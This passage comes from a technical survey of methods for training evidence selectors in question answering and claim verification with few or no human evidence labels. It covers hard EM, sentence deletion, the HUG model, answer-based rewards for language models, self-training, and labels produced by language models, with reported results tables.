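Film reviews were harder still, with accuracy falling to 60.6%, against 90.1% for BERT with the full review. A negative review often praises the acting before criticizing the plot. Because the model judges each sentence alone, training on such reviews pushes it either to treat praise as a sign of a negative review or to lose confidence in clear praise, and it needs that confidence to recognize positive reviews.

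### Training on the likeliest candidate

Another way to limit the choices is to let a rule propose candidates and let training decide between them. Min, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *A Discrete Hard EM Approach for Weakly Supervised Question Answering*, give the example of a question about which composer the pianist Clara Wieck married in 1840. The text mentions "Robert Schumann" six times, but only one mention, which calls him her husband, answers the question. String matching finds all six. If Z is the set of matches, the usual objective adds up their probabilities:

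loss = −log Σ p(z | x), for z in Z

Min and colleagues replaced the sum with the largest single probability:

loss = −log max p(z | x), for z in Z

The method is a "hard" form of expectation-maximization (EM), which alternates between estimating an unobserved variable and fitting the model to that estimate. At each step, hard EM selects the most likely candidate under the current model and trains on it as if it were the gold answer.

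Suppose there are only three mentions, with the probabilities below. The last two columns show how strongly one training step pushes each score up or down:

| Phrase | Probability | Push from the sum | Push from hard EM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schumann as Clara's husband | 0.40 | +0.100 | +0.60 |
| Schumann in the opening sentence | 0.30 | +0.075 | −0.30 |
| Schumann in an episode of "Seinfeld" | 0.10 | +0.025 | −0.10 |
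| All other phrases | 0.20 | −0.200 | −0.20 |

The loss is −log 0.80 = 0.22 with the sum and −log 0.40 = 0.92 with hard EM. The sum raises the scores of all three mentions, including the one about "Seinfeld", whereas hard EM raises the score of the best mention and lowers the others.

Min and colleagues see two problems with summing the probabilities of the three mentions. The loss falls to zero once the probabilities total 1, even if they are split 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The sum also conflicts with how the model is used after training, when it outputs the single most likely phrase. If the mentions had probabilities of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20 and a wrong name had 0.30, the loss would be only 0.36, but the model would output the wrong name.

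Hard EM training would reinforce a mistake if the "Seinfeld" mention happened to start with the highest probability. Min and colleagues reduced this risk by using the sum on some training steps.

Hard EM beat the sum on all six datasets that Min and colleagues tried. The gap was large on the numerical questions of DROP, where many calculations can give the right number by accident. For example, one question asks how much longer one kicker's longest field goal was than another's. The right calculation is 40 − 36, but 41 − 37 also gives 4. With BERT, hard EM answered 52.8% of these numerical questions correctly, compared with 39.7% for the sum. Poor candidates also lowered hard EM's score less. When Min and colleagues loosened the matching rule on NarrativeQA, a dataset of questions about stories, the score fell from 56.1 to 51.1 with the sum and from 58.8 to 58.0 with hard EM.

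One candidate is usually right for the answer phrases and calculations in those experiments, but this is less often true of evidence. In the Beecham example, hard EM would train only on sentence 6, which has the highest product (0.24), and would lower the gold evidence's score. If a claim had several equally good evidence sentences, hard EM would likewise reinforce one and reject the rest.

### Erasing sentences

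In *U3E*, He, Shi and Wu (2022) train an ordinary reader on full documents instead of training a selector on the choices. They then delete one sentence at a time and record how much the reader's score for the correct answer changes. If the score falls from 2.0 to 0.5 when a sentence is deleted, that sentence has an importance of 1.5. The program keeps the sentences with the highest importance. It ignores the direction of the change, so a misleading sentence can also rank highly. He, Shi and Wu defend this by arguing that such a sentence is still relevant.

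Deleting sentences and reading them separately have opposite weaknesses. If two sentences are both needed, as with the Rodney King claim, deleting either one should change the output, so both look important. But if a document states the same fact twice, deleting one copy changes little because the other remains, and both can look unimportant. Glockner and colleagues' method, which reads sentences separately, handles the repeated fact easily but misses two sentences that are needed together.

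The choice of reader also matters. The most accurate version may rely on shortcuts, so He and colleagues prefer versions for which the largest changes come from only a few sentences. On VGaokao, a set of Chinese exam questions, they retrained a reader on the two sentences selected for each question. It answered 64.54% of questions correctly with this rule, 63.93% when the sentences came from the most accurate version, and 64.46% with the full text. They reached 65.96% by trying ten versions and reporting the best result.

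Deletion did better as a source of training labels. On C³, a Chinese multiple-choice dataset, He and colleagues used deletion to label one evidence sentence per training question and trained a model on those labels. The larger of two models had an evidence score of 76.4, compared with 68.0 when trained on labels based on word similarity.

### HUG: choosing documents, then sentences

HUG, the model that Zhao and colleagues built, returns to the marginal likelihood and makes it manageable for evidence spread over several documents. It works in three stages, which give it its name:

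1. **Hop** chooses a set of documents, d.
2. **Union** chooses a set of sentences, zᵢ, in each of those documents and puts them together as z.
3. **Generate** writes the answer, y, from the question and the chosen sentences.

The probability of a particular combination is the product of the three stages:

p(d, z, y | x) = p(d | x) × Π p(zᵢ | dᵢ, x) × p(y | z, x)

In HUG's first stage on HotpotQA, an encoder turns each of the ten paragraphs into a vector, and a small network scores every pair of paragraphs from their two vectors and the difference between them. There are only 45 pairs, so HUG can score them all and convert the scores to probabilities.

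In the second stage, HUG puts a marker in front of every sentence, and the encoder produces a vector for each marker that also reflects the surrounding sentences. HUG averages the markers' vectors to represent a set of sentences, then computes a score from that average. On HotpotQA, it considers sets of up to four sentences. Comparing many sets takes little computation because HUG reuses the vectors it already has.

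Under the published formula, a set's score works out to the average of its sentences' scores, so no set can score higher than its best sentence. The top choice in each paragraph would then always be a single sentence, which would leave out two of the four gold sentences in the Beecham example. Unless the program does more than the formula, the benefit of modelling whole sets comes mainly from the pairs of documents.

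The third stage uses BART, a language model that generates text. For FEVER, BART takes the claim and the chosen facts as input and completes a sentence stating whether the claim is supported or refuted.

#### Approximating the sum

Training maximizes the marginal likelihood,

log Σ p(d, z, y | x)

summed over all document sets d and sentence sets z. The expensive part is running BART on each combination. A paragraph with four sentences has 15 non-empty sets of sentences, so a pair of such paragraphs has 225 combinations and the 45 pairs have 10,125.

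Zhao and colleagues therefore keep only the choices to which the selector currently assigns the highest probability. On HotpotQA, they take the top ten document pairs and the top nine combinations of sentences within each, so BART runs at most 90 times per question. The approximate objective is the same sum, taken over only these combinations. Gold evidence that isn't among them gets no direct credit, and it is most likely to be missing early in training. On FEVER, they allow only sets of neighbouring sentences, which leaves few enough sets to compute the sum exactly.

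Running the reader so often makes training slow. On MultiRC, with 80 sentence sets per question, HUG took 11,544 seconds to train, 26 times as long as the 444 seconds for Glockner and colleagues' method. Once trained, HUG runs the reader only once per question, but it was still ten times slower than their method. Even so, its training time of just over three hours is short compared with the thousands of hours annotators spent on FEVER.

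Without evidence labels, there is also no direct way to tell which saved version of the model selects the best evidence. Zhao and colleagues chose the version with the best answer F1, which was a usable substitute on HotpotQA. A smaller HUG model chosen this way had a sentence F1 of 67.05, compared with 65.82 when chosen by the likelihood of the answers.

#### Why the reader has to need the text

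Zhao and colleagues replaced BART with a model that classifies each answer as right or wrong. Sentence F1 barely changed on FEVER, from 81.5 to 82.0, but fell from 48.4 to 20.0 on MultiRC.

Many MultiRC questions can be answered by common sense. One asks what a judge told a man about the law, and one correct option is that the law is not vindictive. If the classifier can guess this, its probability of being right is about the same whichever sentences the selector picks, so the selector has nothing to learn from. Zhao and colleagues suggest that BART makes better use of the answers because it has to give a high probability to every word.

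#### Why documents have to be chosen together

To test the first stage, Zhao and colleagues built a version of HUG that scores each document separately. They compared the two versions on HotpotQA's bridge questions, where one document leads to the other, and on its comparison questions:

| Question type | How HUG scores documents | Document F1 | Sentence F1 | Answer F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | Separately | 68.6 | 55.2 | 71.6 |
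| Bridge | In pairs | 87.3 | 71.0 | 75.7 |
| Comparison | Separately | 92.9 | 78.9 | 64.8 |
| Comparison | In pairs | 91.1 | 78.1 | 69.7 |

One bridge question is which two rivers meet at the town where Copsi went to live when he became earl of Northumbria. According to the paragraph on Copsi, William the Conqueror sent him back to York, and the paragraph on York names the rivers Ouse and Foss. A third paragraph is about a publisher called Two Rivers Press. York isn't mentioned in the question, so a model that scores paragraphs separately has little basis for ranking the York paragraph above the one on the publisher, whose name matches the question. HUG scores pairs, so the York paragraph can score highly when paired with the Copsi paragraph, which mentions York.

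When HUG scored documents in pairs instead of separately, nearly all of the improvement in evidence on bridge questions came from finding the right documents. Sentence F1 rose only from about 80% to 81% of document F1, so HUG was hardly any better at choosing sentences within those documents. Scoring pairs gave no advantage for evidence on comparison questions, where each document is relevant in its own right.

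The comparison is imperfect because the version with separate scoring also considered fewer candidates in training, the top five documents and top five sentence sets. But this didn't hurt its performance on comparison questions, so it probably doesn't explain the 16-point gap on bridge questions.

### Rewarding language models for right answers

Recent methods apply the same idea to large language models, mostly by rewarding selections that lead to correct answers, as EffComp does in its second phase. This works with any reader because it requires only the reader's answers, not its internal calculations.

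Chen, Shieh and Bing (2026), in *LongRLVR*, proved that a reward for the answer alone becomes very weak when a question needs several pieces of evidence. Suppose the selector includes a necessary piece of text with probability p. The training signal for that piece is at most

p(1 − p) × δ × q

where δ is the most that the piece can add to the expected reward, and q is the probability that the selector has also chosen the other pieces that make it useful. If the selector picks each piece independently with a probability of 0.1, q is 0.1 for a question that needs two pieces and 0.001 for one that needs four. The limit on the signal falls from 0.009δ to 0.00009δ. In their experiments with answer-only rewards, the share of necessary text that the model found soon stopped rising.

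Chen, Shieh and Bing add a second reward for each correct piece, whatever else the model has chosen. With a weight of α, this reward adds a signal of αp(1 − p), or 0.09α in the example, for questions of any length. A 14-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 88.90 on RULER-QA, a test of answering questions from long texts, up from 73.17. But this reward requires labels showing which pieces are correct. They had a larger language model write 46,000 questions and mark the evidence for each, which makes their method distantly supervised.

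Several other methods have also brought evidence labels back:

- *Preview-Guided Memory* (2026) first trains its selector on supporting facts, then rewards sets of passages for correct answers, coverage of the evidence and economical reading. It adds a penalty if the selection loses an answer that the model gets right from the full text.
- *SEEDS* (2026) gives a bonus for opening labelled evidence documents. On HotpotQA, it treats other documents that contain the answer as neutral, which avoids penalizing evidence that annotators may have missed.
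- *Can David Beat Goliath?* (2026) has a language model write questions about chains of linked documents. The chain then serves as the evidence, so nobody has to label it.

Filtering the training questions can also help. *Evidence-State Rewards for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) discards questions where one piece of evidence provides most of the value of the full set, because they give the model little reward for finding the rest.

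#### Staying with answers alone

Some recent methods instead extract more training signal from the answers. *Context-Picker* (2025) starts from a set of passages that leads to a correct answer and removes passages one by one as long as the answer stays correct. Like U3E, it measures a passage's importance by deleting it, but a passage it removes stays out. If two passages state the same fact, the first can therefore be removed, and the second then becomes essential. The selector trains on the resulting minimal sets, with emphasis first on finding all the evidence and later on leaving out the rest.

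*Rethinking the Reranker* (2026) estimates how often a language model answers correctly from a set of passages and gives the highest reward to sets of medium difficulty. This steers the selector away from passages that reveal the answer and makes the language model practise reasoning. This goal is doubtful if the evidence is meant for people, who usually benefit from a passage that states the answer plainly.

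*Learning to Extract Rational Evidence via Reinforcement Learning for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) has a language model reason about the passages before extracting evidence from them. The model then writes the evidence as a connected narrative, which a person can't check as directly as sentences copied from the source.

*Verdicts Without Annotated Evidence* (Nayakanti, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of what a current language model can learn from verdicts alone. The researchers used ContractNLI, in which a system decides whether a contract supports a statement, contradicts it or does not mention it. They hid the human evidence labels until the final evaluation and trained a 9-billion-parameter model in two ways.

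One method is rejection sampling, which resembles the search for a latent variable z. The model being trained and a larger model both write explanations that quote the contract, and the program discards every explanation that ends in the wrong verdict. It then trains the model on the remaining explanation whose quotations best match the contract's wording. Another method trains the model on verdicts alone, without quotations.

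| Training | Verdict accuracy | Evidence F1 | Quotations found word for word in the contract | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.747 | 0.493 | 59.7% | – |
| Rejection sampling | 0.797 | 0.556 | 70.1% | 9.7 |
| Bare verdicts | 0.896 | 0.564 | 72.9% | 2.6 |

Nayakanti and colleagues ran each method once on one dataset, so the small difference in evidence F1 does not show which is better. Still, a model trained to output a single verdict surprisingly became better at quoting evidence. Their explanation is that the model could already find evidence but often failed to quote it, because it quotes nothing when it wrongly decides that the contract does not mention the point. Correcting those verdicts leads it to quote passages it could have found before training.

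## How much do a few human labels add?

Many datasets have a verdict or answer for every example but have the evidence marked in only a few, because marking it is expensive. Those few examples can provide information that the verdicts don't, such as that "lacks cohesion" is evidence for a negative review and "horror" is not. The difficulty is training on both kinds of label at once.

### Two ways to split the task

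Pruthi and colleagues start with n documents that have class labels, of which only m also have marked evidence. Let x be a document, y its label and e its evidence. A good model gives the correct label and evidence a high joint probability, which can be split in two ways:

- Extract, then classify: p(y, e | x) = p(e | x) p(y | e)
- Classify, then extract: p(y, e | x) = p(y | x) p(e | y, x)

The first assumes that the label depends on the document only through the evidence, as in a pipeline whose reader receives only the selected text.

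The two differ in how they handle documents with no marked evidence. The evidence e is unknown in these documents, so the program has to add up the probabilities of every possible choice of e. In the first version, this sum is Σ p(e | x) p(y | e), the same marginal likelihood that makes weak supervision hard to train. A pipeline trained only on gold evidence avoids the sum, but it can use only the m marked documents.

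In the second version the sum is p(y | x) Σ p(e | y, x). The probabilities of all the choices of e add up to 1, so only p(y | x) remains. Training therefore maximizes

Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ) over all n documents + Σ log p(eᵢ | yᵢ, xᵢ) over the m marked ones

Every document trains the classifier, and those with human-marked evidence also train the extractor. But the classifier reads the whole document, so its prediction need not depend on the extracted evidence.

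Pruthi and colleagues use BERT as the classifier and a conditional random field as the extractor. A conditional random field labels a whole sequence of words together and can learn that evidence words tend to be next to each other. The extractor uses BERT's representations of the words, so what BERT learns from the class labels also helps extraction.

The extractor also receives the predicted class and has separate weights for each class, so it is likely to select "brilliant" as evidence in a positive review and unlikely to in a negative one. A user can ask for evidence for both classes. In one mixed review of a thriller, the extractor picked out "cumbersome" as well as praise for the script and direction.

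### What the marked reviews contributed

The film-review experiment used 25,000 training reviews with class labels and 1,200 more from Zaidan and colleagues' collection with marked phrases, so people had marked evidence in under 5% of the total. A second experiment looked for propaganda in news sentences, again with evidence marked in 5% of them. The scores are F1 over individual words:

| Method | Film reviews | Propaganda |
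|---|---|---|
| Words with the highest attention weights, no evidence labels | 27.7 | 27.4 |
| Attention trained to favour marked words | 43.1 | 34.2 |
| Extractor trained on marked evidence only | 42.6 | 39.1 |
| Classifier and extractor together | 45.4 | 41.5 |
| The same, given the predicted class | 46.3 | 41.2 |
| The same, given the true class | 46.8 | 45.0 |

Most of the improvement on film reviews came from the 1,200 marked reviews. An extractor trained on them alone scored about 15 points higher than unsupervised attention, and the class labels added less than four. On propaganda, giving the extractor the predicted class didn't help because the classifier was often wrong.

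With fewer than 100 marked film reviews, supervised attention did best, since it has no new parameters to train. Above 100, the joint method did better. On propaganda, Pruthi and colleagues' methods did best throughout. The joint method's advantage over the extractor alone shrank with more marked examples, so class labels help most when evidence labels are scarce.

Pruthi and colleagues also tested methods that select whole sentences, which scored between 12.3 and 18.1 on film reviews. Scoring by words puts these methods at a disadvantage. If a person marks five words in a 25-word sentence, a selector that picks only that sentence has a precision of 0.20, a recall of 1.00 and an F1 of 0.33.

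The claim that the method would work as well on FEVER or HotpotQA is an inference. "Brilliant" suggests a positive review whatever the film, but a word in a Wikipedia sentence can suggest "supported" only in relation to a claim. HotpotQA's outputs are mostly phrases rather than a small set of classes with their own weights. The argument for classifying first still applies to these tasks, but the gain may not be the same size.

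### Adding evidence labels in a new field

Wadden, Lo and colleagues (2021), in *MULTIVERS*, applied a similar idea to scientific claims. Their model, MultiVerS, reads the claim and the whole abstract together, with a marker after each sentence. One output gives the verdict, and another uses the markers to give each sentence a probability of being evidence. The loss is

L = L(verdict) + λ L(evidence)

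For a document without evidence labels, the program sets λ to 0, so the model learns only to predict the verdict from that document. After training, the model predicts the verdict first. If the verdict is "not enough information", it selects no sentences. Otherwise it selects every sentence with a probability above 0.5, or the sentence with the highest probability if none is above 0.5.

Wadden and colleagues trained on 58,370 claims without evidence labels, made from the titles of medical papers. A title that states a finding becomes a claim that the paper's abstract supports. Removing the "not" from a title such as "smoking does not cause cancer" produces a claim that the abstract refutes. They combined these claims with FEVER and 7,395 examples based on clinical trials, both of which have human evidence labels. They then trained on some or all of the claims in a target dataset.

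The sentence scores below give credit for evidence only when the verdict is also correct. HealthVer and COVIDFact contain claims about COVID-19.

| Target dataset | No target claims | 45 target claims | All target claims | Share of the gain from the first 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact (1,109 training claims) | 27.8 | 45.3 | 67.2 | 44% |
| HealthVer (1,622) | 7.8 | 35.7 | 69.1 | 46% |
| COVIDFact (903) | 23.6 | 37.4 | 43.7 | 69% |

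On SciFact, human labels for 4% of the claims produced 44% of the gain. Some of that gain came from better verdicts, since the verdict-only score rose from 46.7 to 63.3 with the first 45 labeled claims.

Those 45 claims were of little use by themselves:

| Earlier training | SciFact, 45 claims | SciFact, all claims |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8 | 58.4 |
| FEVER | 39.0 | 61.7 |
| FEVER and scientific documents | 45.3 | 67.2 |

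FEVER, which contains evidence labels for many thousands of claims, made the largest difference. The 45 claims mainly adapted a selector already trained on a large human-labelled dataset. The scientific documents added another six points, though some of that gain may come from the clinical-trial examples that do have evidence labels.

Wadden and colleagues also trained a pipeline that selects sentences before giving a verdict. It needed evidence labels for the paper titles, so they labelled the sentences most similar to each claim as evidence. On the three target datasets, the top-ranked sentence under this rule was gold evidence only 43% to 49% of the time. Without target claims, the pipeline scored 12.8 on SciFact, compared with 27.8 for MultiVerS. Its score rose to 39.9 with 45 target claims and to 66.2 with all of them, nearly matching MultiVerS. Leaving evidence unlabelled can therefore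 be better than labelling it badly, at least when there are few gold labels to correct the errors.

### Using an entailment model to label the rest

Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Plausible Extractive Rationalization through Semi-Supervised Entailment Signal*, use a small set of gold labels to produce silver ones. They start from an entailment model, which judges whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The model has already learned this from general datasets, and they adapt it to evidence:

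1. They take 10% of the human evidence labels and convert them. A marked sentence becomes "entailment" if the claim is supported and "contradiction" if it is refuted. Every unmarked sentence becomes "neutral".
2. They train the entailment model further on these examples.
3. The model compares each sentence in the training documents with its claim. A sentence gets a silver evidence label if the model's judgment matches the known verdict.
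4. They train a selector on the silver labels, together with a reader that learns from all the verdicts.

For the supported claim that "Kung Fu Panda" made more than $1 million on its opening day, the model should label a sentence giving its takings as $20.3 million "entailment", and that sentence should become evidence. If the model labelled another sentence as contradicting the claim, the program would reject that sentence because the label conflicts with the verdict. The method also works for true-or-false questions, such as those in MultiRC and BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages.

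| Training for the selector | FEVER sentence F1 | MultiRC sentence F1 | BoolQ sentence F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence labels, information bottleneck | 38.9 | 23.1 | 10.3 |
| Silver labels from the entailment model | 80.1 | 56.4 | 29.6 |
| All gold labels | 83.4 | 64.1 | 76.0 |

The method comes within about three points of full supervision on FEVER but fails on BoolQ, where it selects only a fifth as many sentences as the annotators marked. BoolQ's evidence can span up to six consecutive sentences, and many of them look neutral when the model processes them separately. The Rodney King claim would cause the same problem, since neither of its evidence sentences implies the claim on its own.

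The gold labels matter a great deal. Without step 2, the evidence score on MultiRC fell by 58.9%, to roughly the level of the information bottleneck. A general entailment model tends to accept any sentence on the right subject. In one FEVER example, it selected a sentence that named the person in the claim but did not mention the death the claim was about.

Marking 10% of a large dataset is still a lot of work. In this version of FEVER, people would have to mark evidence for nearly 10,000 of the roughly 98,000 training claims. Yeo and colleagues also don't report results for a selector trained directly on the same 10%, so it is unclear how much the entailment model adds to the gold labels it learned from.

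### Letting a model label its own training data

Self-training removes the separate labelling model. A model predicts evidence for its own training examples, and its most confident predictions become labels for the next round. Niu, Jiao and colleagues (2020), in *A Self-Training Method for Machine Reading Comprehension with Soft Evidence Extraction*, start with no evidence labels at all:

1. They train a model on answers alone. It gives every sentence an attention weight, which determines how much that sentence contributes to the answer.
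2. For each training question, the program takes the sentences with the highest weights as possible evidence.
3. It calculates a confidence score from the probability of the correct answer and the weights of the chosen sentences. With one evidence sentence, a probability of 0.9 and a weight of 0.8 give a confidence of 0.72.
4. It discards examples that fall short on either part, adds the most confident of the rest to the labelled set, and trains a new model on the answers and the new labels.

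The filtering is essential because without it, the new model would train on every label the program sampled from the old model's predictions and would learn only to reproduce the old model.

Niu and colleagues compared the selected sentences with human labels on MultiRC and on yes/no questions from CoQA, a dataset of conversations about a passage:

| Training | CoQA, precision of the top sentence | MultiRC, precision of the top two |
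|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 20.0 | 55.2 |
| Labels from a word-matching rule | 38.4 | 59.6 |
| Self-training, round 1 | 32.7 | 63.3 |
| Self-training, round 2 | 37.3 | 64.4 |
| Self-training, round 3 | 39.9 | 61.6 |
| Gold labels | 53.6 | 65.9 |

Two rounds of self-training brought the MultiRC selector close to the one trained on gold labels, but a third made it worse. On CoQA, Niu and colleagues found that self-training changed 4% of predictions from right to wrong, and later rounds corrected almost half of those mistakes. About 60% of the selected sentences were still wrong after three rounds.

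Self-training can reinforce errors because confidence is a poor test of whether evidence is complete. In the Emily Beecham example, sentence 6 gives the premiere date, so a model could give that sentence nearly all its attention and still answer correctly. The example would pass the filter, and the next model would learn to ignore the three bridge sentences. The program never removes examples from the labelled set, so bad labels stay there.

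A stronger language model doesn't necessarily extract better evidence. With one, answer accuracy on CoQA was 92.6%, but the top evidence sentence was correct only 13.8% of the time before self-training and 19.3% after. Niu and colleagues suggest that stronger models may need the evidence less because they are better at exploiting biases in the data.

#### Starting from a few gold labels

Gold labels can give self-training a better start and keep correcting it. *Self-training with Few-shot Rationalization* (Bhat, Sordoni and Mukherjee, 2021) used 100 examples per class with both verdicts and marked evidence, and treated all other documents as unlabelled. A "teacher" model learns from the gold examples and labels the other documents. A "student" model learns from those labels and becomes the next teacher. Each new teacher trains on the gold examples again, and its low-confidence labels count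 for less.

With 200 labelled claims from FEVER, self-training raised word-level evidence F1 from 15 to 51, compared with 80 when training on all the labels. Other results were erratic. On a dataset of clinical trials, self-training lowered evidence F1 from 30 to 19. With a quarter of FEVER's training data labelled, the same method scored 39, lower than with 200 claims.

The quality of the evidence also began to fall after about ten rounds on most datasets, while the verdicts usually took 12 to 15 rounds to settle. Bhat and colleagues therefore recommend stopping when the evidence gets worse on a validation set, which requires more gold labels.

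### How many labels are enough?

How much a few labels add depends on the task and the size of the model. *UNIREX* (2021) reports one of the smallest drops in score when fewer training examples have evidence labels. The task is to mark the words that show whether a short film-review excerpt is positive or negative, and the score summarizes precision and recall over all possible cut-offs. Random word scores give about 0.45, and training with every evidence label gives 0.83 to 0.86, depending on the model. With evidence marked in just 0.5% of the training examples, the score was still around 0.75. The training program repeats the marked examples so that every batch includes some.

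The entailment method also levels off early, but at a lower score. On MultiRC, Yeo and colleagues' selector scored 56.4 with 10% of the gold labels, 57.9 with 25% and 58.0 with 50%. Training directly on all the gold labels gave 64.1. The selector judges each sentence separately, and extra labels improved it little. A flat curve can therefore mean that the method has reached its limit, even though the labels contain information it can't use.

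Smywiński-Pohl, Libal and colleagues (2025), in *Are Manual Annotations Necessary for Statutory Interpretations Retrieval?*, provide a more recent and detailed curve. Their models rank sentences from court judgments by how well they explain a legal concept, such as whether "vehicle" includes a bicycle. The score compares the top ten sentences with the best possible ranking, which scores 1:

| Labelled sentences per concept, at most | Smaller model | Larger model |
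|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.422 | 0.733 |
| 500 | 0.496 | 0.773 |
| 1,000 | 0.548 | 0.779 |
| All | 0.681 | 0.790 |

The 435-million-parameter model did better with 100 labels per concept than the 184-million-parameter model did with all the labels. But the larger model's score did not rise steadily with more labels, dropping to 0.744 at 600, and its results varied widely between runs. Each model trained on about 20 concepts, so even 100 labels per concept means about 2,000 labels in total.

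Choosing which sentences to label helped only the smaller model. When Smywiński-Pohl and colleagues labelled the 1,000 most promising sentences per concept instead of a random 1,000, the smaller model's score rose from 0.548 to 0.679, almost as high as when it was trained on every label. This estimate is optimistic because they found the promising sentences with a model trained on full labels for other concepts.

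A hundred human-labelled examples may be enough when a language model labels the rest. In *Scaling Performance and Low-Resource Annotation with Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2026), the benefit of adding human examples to the prompt levelled off at about 75 to 100. That task was finding names in text, which is much simpler than deciding which sentences justify a verdict.

None of these curves covers HotpotQA, where a selector has to learn to keep bridge sentences. They also mostly describe small models, and a current language model needs less supervision. The model that Nayakanti and colleagues used on contracts improved at quoting evidence without any gold labels, but their results cannot show how much more it would have improved with a hundred labeled contracts.

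## Can language models replace the annotators?

A language model can take over the annotators' work in two ways. It can label a large set of examples once to train a small selector. Or it can select the evidence itself for each new claim or question, which needs no training data but requires running a large model every time.

### Turning citations into labels

Chirkova, Formal and colleagues (2025), in *Provence*, took the first approach. They trained a selector that removes irrelevant sentences from retrieved text before a reader processes it:

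1. They took 370,000 questions from MS MARCO, a dataset built on web documents, split the documents into passages of one to ten sentences, and retrieved five passages for each question.
2. They gave Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, each question together with one passage and a number for every sentence. The prompt told the model to answer using only the passage, to cite every sentence it used, and to write "No answer" if the passage was no help.
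3. The cited sentences became positive silver labels, and all the others became negative.
4. A program discarded any output that gave an answer but cited nothing.
5. They trained DeBERTa, a much smaller language model, to reproduce the labels.

Without step 4, every sentence in a useful passage would be labeled irrelevant if the answer had no citations. Llama included citations about 90% of the time.

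The trained selector processes the question and passage together and gives each token a probability of being worth keeping. It keeps a sentence if more than half of its tokens pass a threshold, so it can keep the whole passage or none of it.

Many question-answering systems already use a model to rank passages, and Chirkova and colleagues trained one model to do both jobs. The loss for a passage is

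−Σ log P(yₖ) + λ(s − ŝ)²

The first term trains the model to give each token its silver label, yₖ. The second term keeps the model's ranking score for the passage, ŝ, close to the original ranker's score, s. With λ at 0.05, the model still ranked passages about as well as before, so it could also select sentences with almost no extra computation.

They also compared the answering prompt with two simpler ones. Asking Llama to list any information relevant to the question produced a worse selector, probably because passages often contain loosely related material. Asking only for the numbers of the sentences that answer the question worked about as well as the answering prompt or slightly worse, and Llama's behaviour varied more with the prompt's wording.

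The table gives the results with the more cautious of two thresholds. Llama 2 7B was the reader, and another language model scored its answers:

| Dataset | Answer score, full text | Answer score, selected sentences | Text removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 71.8 | 72.4 | 62.2% |
| HotpotQA | 57.0 | 56.7 | 66.4% |
| TyDi QA | 73.9 | 70.5 | 63.0% |
| PopQA | 57.8 | 59.3 | 68.6% |

The selector removed about two-thirds of the text with little effect on the answers, except on TyDi QA. But these scores don't show whether it kept the evidence a person would need. Labelling one passage at a time is a poor way to find bridge sentences. If Llama were given only the paragraph about Emily Beecham, it could not determine when the second season of her series premiered, so it should write "No answer", which would label both bridge sentences in that paragraph as irrelevant. The HotpotQA score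 could stay high anyway, because a reader can often answer from the sentence containing the date.

When Chirkova and colleagues inserted answer sentences at random positions in 100 Wikipedia passages, the selector usually found them, but it did worse when they were at the very beginning or end of a passage. They attribute this to a shortage of such cases in the silver labels used to train it.

Automatic labelling has the advantage that adding examples requires only computing time. Training on all 370,000 questions gave better results than training on 87,000. *XProvence* (2026) extended the method to other languages, partly by using a multilingual model, Aya Expanse 8B, as the labeller.

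### Showing the labeller the verdict

Llama had to generate the answers itself. In *Extractive Fact Decomposition for Interpretable Natural Language Inference in one Forward Pass*, Popovič and Färber (2025) instead gave their labelling model the correct output and asked only for the text that justifies it. Their task was entailment, which resembles checking a claim. In one example, Toronto Sun Publishing bought the Ottawa Sun in 1988 according to the text, but in the late nineties according to the statement. Given the label "contradiction", the model only has to mark the part about 1988.

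Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B labelled about a million examples across eight datasets. Its spans overlapped 69% with manually marked ones. Popovič and Färber also judged 30 of its written explanations and found only 2 of low quality. They had chosen the model and prompt by testing 15 models and 20 prompts on manually annotated data. If the 69% comes from the same data, it is slightly optimistic.

Showing a model the verdict lets a weaker model do the labelling, but it may find a justification for whatever label it receives. Suppose a dataset wrongly labels the claim "Shakira is Canadian" as refuted. A model given this label will probably mark the sentence calling her a Colombian singer, which is insufficient evidence under FEVER's guidelines. The wrong verdict then has plausible-looking evidence attached, and a selector trained on it learns to accept similar sentences. Good overlap on correctly labelled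 examples doesn't rule out this problem.

The alternative is to hide the verdict and keep the evidence only if the model reaches the right verdict by itself. *Learning to Explain* (2026) applied this filter to word-level labels, after choosing the labelling model by comparing several with human annotations. The rejection sampling that Nayakanti and colleagues used on contracts works the same way. Because their dataset also has human evidence, they could check the resulting labels directly:

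| Way of choosing among explanations with the right verdict | Precision | Recall | F1 | At least one correct passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the first | 0.915 | 0.534 | 0.675 | 83.0% |
| Take the one whose quotations best match the contract | 0.890 | 0.569 | 0.694 | 90.0% |
| Take the closest to the human evidence | 0.936 | 0.593 | 0.726 | 91.1% |

The evidence the models marked was mostly right, but it left out more than 40% of what people had marked. Even using the human labels to pick the best available explanation (last row) gave a recall of only 0.593. Better filtering would not have helped much, because the explanations were incomplete. With the method used in the paper (middle row), a tenth of the examples had the right verdict but no correct passage.

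The filter also removes difficult examples. The two labelling models made 75,334 attempts at 7,191 training examples and never reached the recorded verdict for 253 of those examples. Some of the 253 may have the wrong verdict, in which case dropping them is useful. Others may just be hard, and a selector needs hard examples.

Few tests compare selectors trained on model labels with selectors trained on human ones. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) did so for a system that retrieves accounting regulations. One version was trained on 1,616 human-labelled pairs, and another on 4,930 pairs whose labels several language models all agreed on. For regulations that did not appear in training, the share found in the top 15 results was 36% with human labels and 40% with model labels. For regulations that did appear in training, the share found in the top five was 6.2% with human labels and 4.7%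 with model labels. The confidence intervals overlapped, and the test included only 25 regulations absent from training, so it can't show which labels were better. The results do suggest that a larger set of model labels can substitute for a smaller set of human ones.

A selector can also learn from human and automatic labels together. *UltraBERT-JEV* (Mohapatra, 2026) trained a 380-million-parameter model on human-marked evidence and on labels selected automatically with a reward. The model ranked the annotated sentences higher than the existing methods ContextCite and AT2 did, but that comparison doesn't show how much the automatic labels contributed.

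### How closely models match people

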